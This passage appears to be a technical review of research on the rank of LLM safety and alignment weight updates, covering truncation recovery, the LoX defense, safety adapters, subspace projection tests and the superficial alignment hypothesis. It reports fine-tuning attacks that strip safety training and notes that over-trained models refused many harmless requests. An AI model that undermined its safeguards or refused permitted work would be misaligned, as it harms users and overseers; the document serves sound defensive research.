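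To count as recovered, the truncated model's attack success rate had to be less than 0.01 above the full model's. The test set had 100 harmful requests, and a response counted as a successful attack only if GPT-4o mini gave it the worst of five safety ratings. Each successful attack adds 0.01 to the rate, and the fully trained model answered none of the requests, so the truncated model could not answer any either. This standard is strict, but the sample is small enough that a model that answers 2% of harmful requests would still pass about 13% of the time.

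The exact ranks are uncertain too. Perin and colleagues tried ranks 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, so the largest run, which recovered at rank six, could have recovered at five. They also note that the result is not deterministic, because a language model does the judging. The gap between three and six is therefore weak evidence that more safety data requires more directions, especially since both Mistral models needed three.

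The update is much less concentrated than the refusal behavior. In the largest run, the ten strongest directions of each matrix held on average about 39% of the update's norm, or roughly 15% of its energy (squared norm). The ten strongest directions of a square noise matrix of that size would hold about 1% of its energy, so the leading directions are strong, but most of the energy is in the remaining directions. It takes about 2,000 directions to reach 93%. Nearly all of this energy is unnecessary for refusing the 100 test requests.

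Perin and colleagues report only the attack success rate of the truncated models, so these measurements don't show whether the six directions are specific to safety. The directions might also have restored helpful conversation, particularly since HH-RLHF covers both safety and helpfulness. A truncated model that produced nonsense would also have passed, because nonsense does not receive the worst safety rating. A low recovery rank isn't unique to safety either. Amazon's narrow fine-tunes, which had learned medical and financial question formats, kept most of their performance at rank 32.

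### Strengthening the leading directions

Perin and colleagues went on to use these directions as a defense. Later fine-tuning often weakens safety, even if the new data is harmless, and they suspected that it does so by counteracting the strongest directions of the safety update. Their method, LoX, strengthens those directions before anyone fine-tunes the model further:

W = W_base + ΔW + α × (ΔW truncated to rank k).

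Setting k = 6 and α = 1.25 makes the top six directions of the safety training update 2.25 times as strong and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. The table gives the attack success rate for the model from the largest run after further fine-tuning.

| Later fine-tuning data | Without strengthening | With strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% |
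| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Ten examples that teach absolute obedience | 84% | 42% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

Strengthening hardly changed mathematics accuracy after the GSM8K fine-tuning, which was 36.5% with it and 37.1% without. The obedience result is very uncertain because it averages three runs that ranged from 12% to 77%. The defense was also less reliable on models with less safety training. For the Llama model trained on 22,500 examples, strengthening cut the attack success rate after GSM8K from 47% to 13% but raised it from 69% to 81% after the obedience attack.

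Strengthening a few directions protected the model better than strengthening the whole update, which also made its output incoherent at a smaller α. The best number of directions for robustness was not always the recovery rank, though. At α = 1, the obedience attack succeeded 47% of the time with six strengthened directions, 7% with 100, 58% with 500 and 85% with all of them. Perin and colleagues did not test a random set of six directions from the same update, which would have been a useful control.

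Before any further fine-tuning, strengthening the leading directions also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and its scores for clarity, factuality and depth fell too. Its refusals became as short as "No". Strengthening the full-rank update lowered helpfulness more, to 1.53. The leading directions are therefore a better target than the whole update, but they do not affect only safety.

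The evidence for the suspected mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the defense. Perin and colleagues calculated how much of the update's norm lies in the safety subspace before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. For the top ten directions, this share fell from 0.39 to 0.22 in the largest run and from 0.43 to 0.17 in the smallest, and models with larger drops generally lost more safety. But the share would fall even if fine-tuning left the safety directions untouched, because changes in other directions increase the total norm. The GSM8K fine-tuning used ten times the learning rate of the safety training, so its update may have been larger. The safety losses are also uncertain, since the paper gives the attack success rate of the smallest run after GSM8K as 33%, 47% and 53% in different places.

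### Safety adapters

Truncation is applied after training has already spread the update over hundreds of directions. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead limited the rank in advance by training low-rank adapters on models that already followed instructions. They trained on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards), each paired with a safe response. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where "mixed data" includes an additional 12,000 general instruction examples.

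| Version | Attack success rate (WildJailbreak) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.3% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.3% | 7.10 | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| Adapter, safety data only | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone made the model refuse many harmless requests, which probably explains the collapse in its knowledge score. The adapter made the model nearly as safe and barely affected its other skills. The pattern was similar on Qwen2.5-7B, while Mistral-7B lost a little more with the adapter, falling from 56.8% to 53.4% on the knowledge test. The two methods also differed in learning rate, which was ten times as high for the adapters as for full fine-tuning. Still, the experiment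 shows that a low-rank update can add safety with little loss of other skills.

Mou and colleagues argue that this happens because the adapter's directions are nearly perpendicular to the pretrained ones. They compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with those of the pretrained weights and recorded the largest cosine between any pair. This was typically below 0.1 for adapters, versus more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

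A value below 0.1 is roughly what random directions would produce. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. A model with 224 weight matrices has about 14,000 such pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be about 0.06 by chance. An adapter's input directions may also look random for a reason unrelated to safety, since they lie in the span of the rows of A, which start out random. Training on finance and code examples gave higher values than training on safety data, so the data's content seems to matter, but Mou and colleagues made this comparison on only one model.

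The explanation also needs a stronger condition than the one they measured.

1. Split an input x into a part x₀ along the pretrained input directions and a part x_Δ along the update's input directions.
2. The updated layer produces W₀x₀ + W₀x_Δ + ΔWx₀ + ΔWx_Δ.
3. If the two sets of directions are perpendicular, then W₀x_Δ and ΔWx₀ are zero. The pretrained weights and the update then act on separate parts of the input and don't interfere.

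The third step holds only if the comparison covers every input direction that W₀ uses. A square pretrained matrix of full rank uses every input direction, so no update can be perpendicular to all of them. A low cosine with the top eight directions shows only that the update overlaps little with the inputs to which W₀ responds most strongly. The two can still interfere in thousands of other directions.

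#### Adapter rank and hidden states

Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect on the safety adapters. High ranks somewhat reduced the safety gains, and very low ranks harmed general skills somewhat more. On Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tried, rank 16 worked best. That adapter lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 29.6% to 6.1%, but mathematics accuracy also fell from 74.8% to 71.0%.

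They also trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 on Llama-3.1-8B and counted the non-negligible singular values. The count equaled the adapter rank every time. An adapter therefore uses every direction available to it, whether or not safety needs them all, so we can't use the count to determine how many directions safety needs. The recovery rank measures this more directly.

In the study's most informative measurement, Mou and colleagues ran 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts through the starting and safety-trained models and measured the distance between the two models' hidden states at the last token of each prompt. The supervised adapters moved the hidden states less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts but more on jailbreak prompts, even though the adapters' weight updates were larger in most layers. The adapters' effect therefore depends on the type of prompt. This doesn't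 show that their directions are specific to safety, because an update can mainly affect hidden states on harmful prompts and still share many directions with other skills.

### Choosing the rank by entropy

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried to extract a safety component that does not affect other skills and add it to models that had lost safety through fine-tuning. They obtained the safety direction by damaging a safe model.

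1. Fine-tune the safe model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers. Subtract the resulting weights from the safe model's weights to get a "safety vector", which points from unsafe to safe.
2. Run the safe model on 128 harmful questions with its own refusals, and record the outputs of each weight matrix. Standardize these outputs and take their SVD.
3. Keep the r strongest output directions, and project the safety vector onto them.
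4. Add the projected vector to the fine-tuned model, with extra weight on the strongest directions.

The rank r depends on the entropy of the outputs' energy shares pᵢ, and the method keeps the smallest r for which

(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over the first r directions) / (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over all directions) > η,

where η is a threshold between 0 and 1. This rule usually keeps more directions than an energy threshold would, because weak directions contribute more to entropy than to energy. Take the earlier example spectrum with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. At η = 0.8 the entropy rule keeps 78 directions, whereas 61 are enough to hold 80% of the energy.

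The r this rule selects describes the layer's outputs during refusals, not the safety vector. If those outputs vary in many directions, r will be large even if the safety vector has a single strong direction. This r is therefore not comparable to the recovery rank of Perin and colleagues, which is based on the weight update and a test of behavior.

After Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned to classify news articles, it refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Adding the projected vector raised refusals to 100% and lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an existing method that adds the whole safety vector, raised refusals to only 51% and lowered accuracy to 69%.

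A second experiment is more directly relevant to specificity. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jailbreak data to make it safer, then added only the low-rank component of that change to the original model. They compared the result with adding the whole change and with DARE, a method that sets some of an update's values to zero before merging it.

| Version | Refusals on AdvBench | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Reasoning (BBH) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) |
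|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87% | 82.8 | 68.3 | 81.7 |
| Whole safety update | 98% | 81.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| DARE | 98% | 81.0 | 20.0 | 45.9 |
| Low-rank component | 98% | 84.5 | 68.5 | 81.9 |

The low-rank component kept the gain in refusals without the severe damage to reasoning and instruction-following. The discarded part of the update must have caused most of that damage, so at least this update could be separated into a useful and a harmful part. The main comparisons don't include a random projection of the same rank or a uniformly shrunken safety update, either of which might also have reduced the damage. Uniform shrinkage was a strong control when Altaf re-tested the Timber edit.

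Refusals rose steadily with the threshold η and approached 100% only above 0.8, while the quality of the model's medical answers fell slightly. At η = 0.5, restoring safety required a weight of more than 2.5 on the leading directions. These results are compatible with a low-dimensional safety component, but a threshold of 0.8 does not itself imply that only a few directions matter.

### Projecting later fine-tuning onto the safety directions

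In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether the leading directions of an alignment update serve safety alone. They reasoned that, if so, harmful fine-tuning should depend on these directions and useful fine-tuning should not. They tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

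For each model, they took the SVD of the update from the base to the aligned version and kept its k strongest output directions, U_k. They fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics examples in one run and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs in another. They then projected each new update onto the alignment directions,

ΔW_kept = U_k U_kᵀ ΔW_new,

and added the result to the aligned model. GSM8K accuracy measured how much useful learning survived, and GPT-4o mini scored the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

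Two controls replaced U_k, one with k random singular directions of the alignment update and the other with the leading directions of a random matrix. The table compares the top 25% of alignment directions with the random-matrix control.

| Model | Mathematics: aligned model, full update | Top 25% | Random 25% | Harm score: aligned model, full update | Top 25% | Random 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
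| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The share of energy that survived projection grew in proportion to k and was about the same for all three kinds of directions. This held for both useful and harmful updates, so neither kind of fine-tuning was concentrated in the alignment directions. But energy inside those directions affected both mathematics performance and harmfulness more than the same amount in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in the leading directions strongly affects the model, and that these directions do not encode safety.

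The effect was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics, though. Averaged over the five models, the top 25% of directions kept 29% of the improvement in mathematics, compared with 20% for random directions, and 37% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 13%. The harmfulness effect was also larger with half of the directions. This suggests that the alignment directions matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, although the mathematics gains were small enough for rounding to affect the averages.

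The tilt disappeared when Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The top 25% of directions kept 27% of the mathematics gain and 20% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 19% and 12% for random directions, an advantage of about eight points in both cases.

The mixture was meant to test whether removing the alignment directions could filter out harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues report that removal lowered harmfulness and mathematics accuracy together, with no selective effect on harmfulness. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the table captions describe keeping the directions, and the scores rise with k, as they would if the captions were correct. The averages above assume that they are.

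#### The strength of the safety training

The alignment updates of released models reflect much more than safety training, so they are poorly suited to finding a subspace related only to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned two base models on safe answers alone and repeated the test with those updates. The results were similar, but the safety training had little effect. It lowered the harm score of Llama-2-7B from 4.27 to 3.54 and that of Llama-3.2-1B from 4.13 to 3.41, whereas Meta's aligned version of Llama-2-7B scored 1.74. Not finding safety in the leading directions of these updates is therefore weak evidence about updates that improve safety more.

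They also found the same pattern in a Llama-3.2-1B model that they trained with DPO on 10,000 safety preferences. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, they tried projecting ten different layers, one at a time, and no layer's projection separated safety from useful learning. General knowledge stayed stable under all these projections on the two Qwen models where they checked it, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests that sound harmful. Neither a general loss of ability nor a tendency to refuse everything therefore explains the results.

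### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace might still exist outside the leading directions of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one by comparing the updates from alignment, harmful fine-tuning and useful fine-tuning. For each update, they kept enough output directions to hold a chosen share of its energy. They then measured the overlap between each pair as Altaf did, but divided by the size of the smaller subspace instead of by 16. Random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ directions out of d would overlap by max(k₁, k₂)/d on average.

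All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. In no layer of any of the five models did alignment and harmful fine-tuning overlap the most. They should have if they changed the same safety directions in opposite ways. For the aligned models, the pair that overlapped most was usually useful and harmful fine-tuning.

This ranking probably has a simpler cause. The useful and harmful updates start from the same aligned weights and use the same optimizer settings, while the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from a long, varied training process. Altaf's runs on one model with different kinds of text also overlapped far more than chance. Harmful fine-tuning could also undo the effect of the alignment update without reversing it, by suppressing refusals through other directions. The result counts against a single subspace that all safety-related training must use, but not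 against the idea that an individual update is concentrated in a few directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar lack of separation in hidden states. They compared the leading directions of the last token's hidden states across three sets of 5,000 prompts, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. Mathematics and harmful prompts shared more directions than expected by chance, and in some models the mathematics set overlapped more with the harmful sets than those sets did with each other. The results were consistent when they replaced the mathematics prompts with harmless ones from a data set about refusals.

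Leading directions are a crude way to answer this question because they show where hidden states vary most, and much of that variation may come from features that all prompts share, such as grammar and position. A direction that determines whether the model refuses could hold very little of the energy and so not appear among the leading directions. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find single directions in hidden states that control refusal in a particular model, but they argue that such control is local and does not establish a stable subspace that serves only safety and survives further training.

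### Which findings conflict

The recovery rank of Perin and colleagues is compatible with the projection test of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a few directions can be enough to restore refusals even if changes along them also affect other skills. In the study that provides the main evidence for concentration, strengthening the top six directions reduced helpfulness, which suggests that changes along those directions affect more than refusals.

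Perin and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the leading directions of the safety update, but results from Ponkshe and colleagues conflict with this account. When they kept only the part of the harmful update along the top 1% of alignment directions in Llama-2-7B, about 40 directions, the harm score rose from 1.74 to 1.81. It rose to 3.41 with the full harmful update and to 1.77 with a random 1% of directions. Most of the damage evidently needs directions outside the top 40. The comparison is not exact because one alignment update is from Meta's release and the other is from a DPO run. LoX could still work under either account, because a strong enough push toward refusal can outweigh damage in other directions.

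In their adapter study, Mou and colleagues compare safety updates with the strongest pretrained directions, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues compare alignment updates with later fine-tuning. An adapter can avoid the strongest pretrained directions and still share directions with later fine-tuning. The adapter results show that low-rank training can find a safety update with few side effects, which does not require a subspace specific to safety.

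Zhou and colleagues claim that the safety subspace is isolated from general capabilities and stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning. This claim is the hardest to reconcile with the projection results. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that adding a projected safety component to a finished model reduces its usefulness only slightly. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the same directions can filter what a model learns afterward, and found that filtering reduces usefulness too.

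No one has run both kinds of test on one strongly safety-trained model. Researchers could truncate the update to each rank from one to ten, measure helpfulness and attack success at each rank, and repeat the measurements with random directions from the same update. If refusals returned at rank three and helpfulness only at rank 100, safety would be concentrated and at least partly specific. If both returned at about the same rank, the few directions that Perin and colleagues found would be better described as the start of assistant behavior in general.

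## What rank says about the superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers who debate whether a few directions hold safety, or assistant behavior in general, assume that alignment training puts something substantial into the weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that it adds little. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. The hypothesis has a testable corollary, that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

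### The evidence from outputs

To test the corollary, they fine-tuned LLaMa 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. These comparisons date from April 2023 and measure which answer people prefer, a judgment in which style counts most. LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training data included only 13 examples about harmful requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

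*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) compared the next-token predictions of base and aligned models. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first, and where they differed, the change was often stylistic. The paper's URIAL method, which gives a base model a fixed prompt with a few examples, greatly narrowed the gap between it and the aligned model without changing any weights.

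The main objection is that these tests reward style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples per task. Accuracy in mathematics, coding and multi-step question answering kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. A Llama-3 8B model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems, against 46.5% for the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o, judging the two models' answers to those problems, preferred the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's answer 0.24% of the time.

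Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

Better scores after more training don't show where the ability came from, though, because extra examples may just bring out more of what pretraining taught. This seems to have happened in one of their own experiments, which tested the model on 100 news events after its knowledge cutoff. Training on multi-step questions that contained no information about those events raised accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 32%. The model must have known or been able to guess more of the answers than it had been giving.

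### How much alignment the output layer can reproduce

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how much of alignment is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing only its output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every next token. They froze the rest of the base model and trained that matrix to imitate the chat model's predictions. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B.

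| Version | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Harm score (lower is safer) | Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| Base with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 1.29 | 41% |
| Base tuned with the LIMA method | 5.8% | 4.63 | 42% |
| Base with a new output matrix | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |

The new output matrix reproduced all of the safety gain and, averaged over the 7B and 13B models, 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one example, the modified base model laid out a shopping problem in neat steps, as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

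Their definition of "superficial" does not depend on rank. Llama-2-7B's output matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so a change that is entirely superficial by this definition can have rank 4,096. Altaf's rank measurements exclude this matrix.

### Counting bits

A restatement from 2026 drops the word "knowledge" and asks how much information adaptation needs. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

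C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that, given access to θ, scores at least δ on task T.

The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, short programs suffice for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. A prompt, a small training set and an adapter all count as programs, so their lengths can be compared. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the measured lengths are only upper bounds.

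Some of the programs were very short. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%. Reaching the best score sometimes took a much longer program. SmolLM3 3B kept improving on GSM8K until the program was about 6 gigabytes long, when it scored 58.4%. Its fully post-trained version scored 82.8%, which suggests that developers' full training does more than a short adaptation can, although the post-training data included GSM8K training problems.

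This definition also addresses the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues. It includes a target score, so a model can be easy to adapt to 70% and hard to adapt to 90%, and more data can keep helping without contradicting the hypothesis. But the hypothesis can then no longer be judged with a single yes or no. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial.

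The rank of an update does not determine the length of the program needed to produce it. A short program can generate a random matrix of full rank from a seed and a line of code. A rank-one change to every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about three million numbers, or 48 million bits at 16 bits each, which is about 40 times the length of the 151-kilobyte program. The training data can also be much smaller than any compressed form of the update. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate their GSM8K training set at about 30 million bits, whereas storing one sign per weight, as BitDelta does, would take 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. A small training set can therefore produce an update of high rank.

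### From shallow training to low rank

The argument from rank uses the superficial alignment hypothesis to predict what the weight changes will look like. It starts from an expectation Altaf describes, that superficial alignment would leave a small, structured footprint. The argument has four steps.

1. Alignment mostly selects a style that the pretrained model already supports.
2. Selecting a style should need only a small change to the weights.
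3. A small change should use few directions.
4. So if an alignment update has low rank, alignment is probably superficial.

The output evidence supports the claim about style for refusals and for the form of answers, but only partly for mathematics.

Even if alignment mainly teaches style, the weight change need not be small. The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns how little training is enough, but a released chat model results from one particular recipe, which may have continued long after the model learned the style. The size of an update also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, as the rough prediction of Altaf's DPO update size from its SFT update showed.

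A small update isn't necessarily low rank, because none of the rank measures depends on an update's size. In the released models, smaller updates tended to be more concentrated, but there were exceptions, and differences in training length could produce the pattern.

The weakest part of the argument is the conclusion that a low-rank update is superficial. Low rank supports the hypothesis only if deeper training would usually give a higher rank. In Altaf's controls, ordinary Wikipedia text gave updates about as concentrated as instruction data did, shuffled text gave the most concentrated updates, and preference labels made no visible difference. Low-rank updates can also add new knowledge. When Iofinova and Alistarh changed one fact in their small transformer, the update had a rank under 40 out of 256, although the new fact was by construction absent from pretraining.

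High rank is equally hard to interpret. A long tail of weak directions could come from the optimizer, from details of individual examples or from rounding, even if the useful part of the training were trivial.

### The effective rank of the whole weight matrix

*Timber* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) also argues from rank, but it uses the full weight matrix W instead of the update. It compares the eRank of W before and after post-training in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using three layers per model, near the bottom, middle and top. The base and chat versions had nearly identical eRanks. For example, one key matrix in Qwen3-14B had an eRank of 935 in both. Across all the models, the eRank averaged about 85% of the maximum.

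They reason from this to superficiality as follows.

1. The eRank measures the effective dimensionality of a weight matrix.
2. Post-training leaves the eRank almost unchanged, so it leaves the dimensionality almost unchanged.
3. Post-training must therefore largely preserve the singular subspaces of the weights and mainly apply linear transformations among them.
4. The model therefore retains its pretrained knowledge, and post-training is superficial.

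The inference about subspaces doesn't follow, because the eRank depends only on the singular values. If someone kept the singular values of every matrix but replaced all the singular directions with random ones, the eRank would stay the same, and the model would almost certainly produce nonsense. The eRank also doesn't change when all the singular values are scaled by the same factor. It therefore can't detect either of the two changes that He and Cao found after post-training, a nearly uniform scaling of the singular values and a rotation of the singular directions.

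### Weyl's inequality

Even the singular values can hardly move when the update is small because, by Weyl's inequality, none can change by more than the largest singular value of the update:

|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW) for every i.

The proof uses a companion to the Eckart–Young theorem. Truncating the SVD also gives the best low-rank approximation when the error is the most that the difference between the matrix and its approximation can stretch any unit input. Under this measure, the smallest possible error at rank i − 1 is σᵢ.

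1. Let B be the best approximation to W of rank i − 1. Its error is σᵢ(W).
2. Use the same B to approximate W + ΔW. The difference is now (W − B) + ΔW, which stretches a unit input by at most σᵢ(W) + σ₁(ΔW).
3. The best approximation to W + ΔW can't be worse than B, so σᵢ(W + ΔW) ≤ σᵢ(W) + σ₁(ΔW).
4. Starting from W + ΔW and subtracting ΔW gives the same limit in the other direction.

Suppose we add to a square matrix W a random update 12.7% as large, which is the relative size of the real update to Qwen3-0.6B. The largest singular value of a square random matrix is about twice its root-mean-square singular value, so no singular value of W can move by more than about 25% of W's root-mean-square singular value. Most move much less, because the sum of their squares grows by only about 0.127², or 1.6%. The eRank combines hundreds of these slightly changed values into one number, which doesn't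 change if they all grow by the same factor.

The limit is loose for the weakest singular values, which can change a lot relative to their size, and the eRank gives weak directions more weight than most measures do. Altaf therefore treats the inequality as an explanation rather than proof, and measures the effect of random updates directly.

### Random updates of the same size

Altaf first reproduced the main observation. The eRank of the base weights was 84% of the maximum in Qwen3-0.6B and 86% in Qwen3-8B, and post-training changed it by 0.13% and 0.06%. The comparison then added a random matrix G to each weight matrix, scaled to the size of the real update:

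W + G × ‖ΔW‖ / ‖G‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the energy. In all seven pairs of base and instruct models, both the real and the random updates changed the eRank of W by at most 0.5%.

Altaf then ran the altered versions of Qwen3-0.6B on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. One version was a stricter control that kept the singular values of the real update and randomized only its directions.

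| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in eRank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + random update, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base + random update, second draw | 4.8% | not given |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base + real update (the instruct model) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct model + random update | 11.9% | not given |

A random update that destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics left the eRank within half a percent of its old value. The real update, which produced a working assistant, changed it by even less. A nearly unchanged eRank is therefore compatible with a superficial change, a deep change or severe damage.

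The row with the real singular values also bears on arguments from the rank of ΔW. Its update has the same spectrum as the real one, so all five rank measures give both the same value. But the directions don't account for the whole gap between 5.8% and 64.5%, because the two versions also differ in their prompts and in their embeddings, which post-training changed by 13%.

The 256-token limit explains some of the lost accuracy, since it cut off 29–59% of the damaged base models' answers, compared with 5% of the intact model's. But the damaged models' finished answers were right only 7–8% of the time, compared with 63% for the intact model.

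The base and instruct models also used different prompts. With the base model's prompt, which included eight worked examples, the base weights plus the real update solved only 19.9% of the problems. Altaf attributes much of this to long chat-style answers, 59% of which hit the length limit, and notes that this version kept the base model's embeddings. Of the answers that finished, 42% were right, still far above the 7–8% for random updates.

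The test covers one small model and one task, and it probably shows more damage than the same test would on most chat models. The Qwen3-0.6B update is the largest of the seven, at 12.7% of the size of the weights. A random update the size of the Qwen2.5-1.5B update, which is 1.2%, might do little harm. But one clear case is enough to refute the inference, which holds only if an unchanged eRank rules out a large change in what the model does.

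Wu and colleagues could point to a smaller signal in the seven pairs. The random update changed the eRank of W 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real one did, so post-training changes the weights in a structured way. But fine-tuning on almost anything changes them in a more structured way than noise does. To support the hypothesis, the change in eRank from post-training would also have to be smaller than the change from an equal amount of training that taught the model something new.

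### Evidence that would support the hypothesis

Two studies of weights bear more directly on the hypothesis than the eRank does. In one, He and Cao argue that post-training only rotates directions that pretraining already formed, and that it must therefore rely on pretrained abilities. But the first claim holds for any change to a full-rank square matrix that keeps its rank full. The singular directions before and after both span the whole space, so some rotation or reflection always turns one set into the other. The random updates that wrecked Qwen3-0.6B would fit the same description in any square matrix. He and Cao also observe that input and output directions rotate together, but any small update tends to produce this.

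In *Spectral Rewiring*, Zhang and colleagues claim that the part of an RL update that improves reasoning lies largely in the base model's spectral space. This would support the superficial alignment hypothesis if a few strong pretrained directions could express everything RL teaches, because RL would then be reweighting existing channels. But their projection doesn't seem to restrict square matrices at all, and the one model that went straight from pretraining to RL, the case the hypothesis concerns, needed 30% of the directions.

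Recovery ranks bear more directly on the hypothesis because they measure how much of an update a behavior needs. In separate experiments on Llama-2-7B, three to six directions were enough to restore safety, and Chen and colleagues reproduced it by changing only the output matrix. Mathematics was harder to recover with either method. Truncating Meta's chat update to rank 128 restored about 46% of its GSM8K gain, and the new output matrix restored 53%. The weight-level evidence therefore supports the hypothesis for refusals, and probably for answer format, but not for everything that alignment training changes.

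A fair test would compare alignment with training designed to be deep. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on conversations about subjects it already knows, and another on documents full of facts it can't know, using the same number of tokens and steps and the same learning rate. They would then truncate both updates to a range of ranks and measure how much of each gain remained, with random directions as a control. If alignment is superficial in a way that shows up in rank, a few directions should recover the assistant's gains on every benchmark, while recovering the factual gains should take many more. The documents would have to contain many new facts, because a fairly low-rank update can change a single fact.

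## Adapter-rank sweeps for supervised, preference and reinforcement training

A rank sweep tests how large an adapter must be to learn a behavior from the beginning, which truncating a finished update does not show. Researchers train adapters of several ranks and one model with no rank limit on the same data, then look for the smallest adapter that performs as well as the unrestricted model. Each run needs its own learning rate, because adapters usually learn best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. If a sweep uses one rate throughout, a rank can look inadequate only because its learning rate was wrong.

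### Supervised training at ranks 1 to 512

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines varied the adapter rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tried a range of learning rates for each rank and for full fine-tuning. The supervised runs made one pass over Tulu 3, a broad mix of instruction-following examples, or part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked solutions to reasoning problems. The researchers compared log loss, which falls as the model gives the reference answers higher probability, so that the results would not depend on one benchmark.

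The plots show the lowest loss that any learning rate had reached by each step, for each rank. Full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters followed nearly the same curve, on which the loss fell by a constant amount each time the number of steps doubled. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then fell behind, the smallest ones soonest. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so an adapter that is too small learns less efficiently from its training data but does not hit a hard limit. The plots make every setting look slightly better than it would in practice, because the best learning rate early in training may not be the best one later, and a developer has to choose one in advance.

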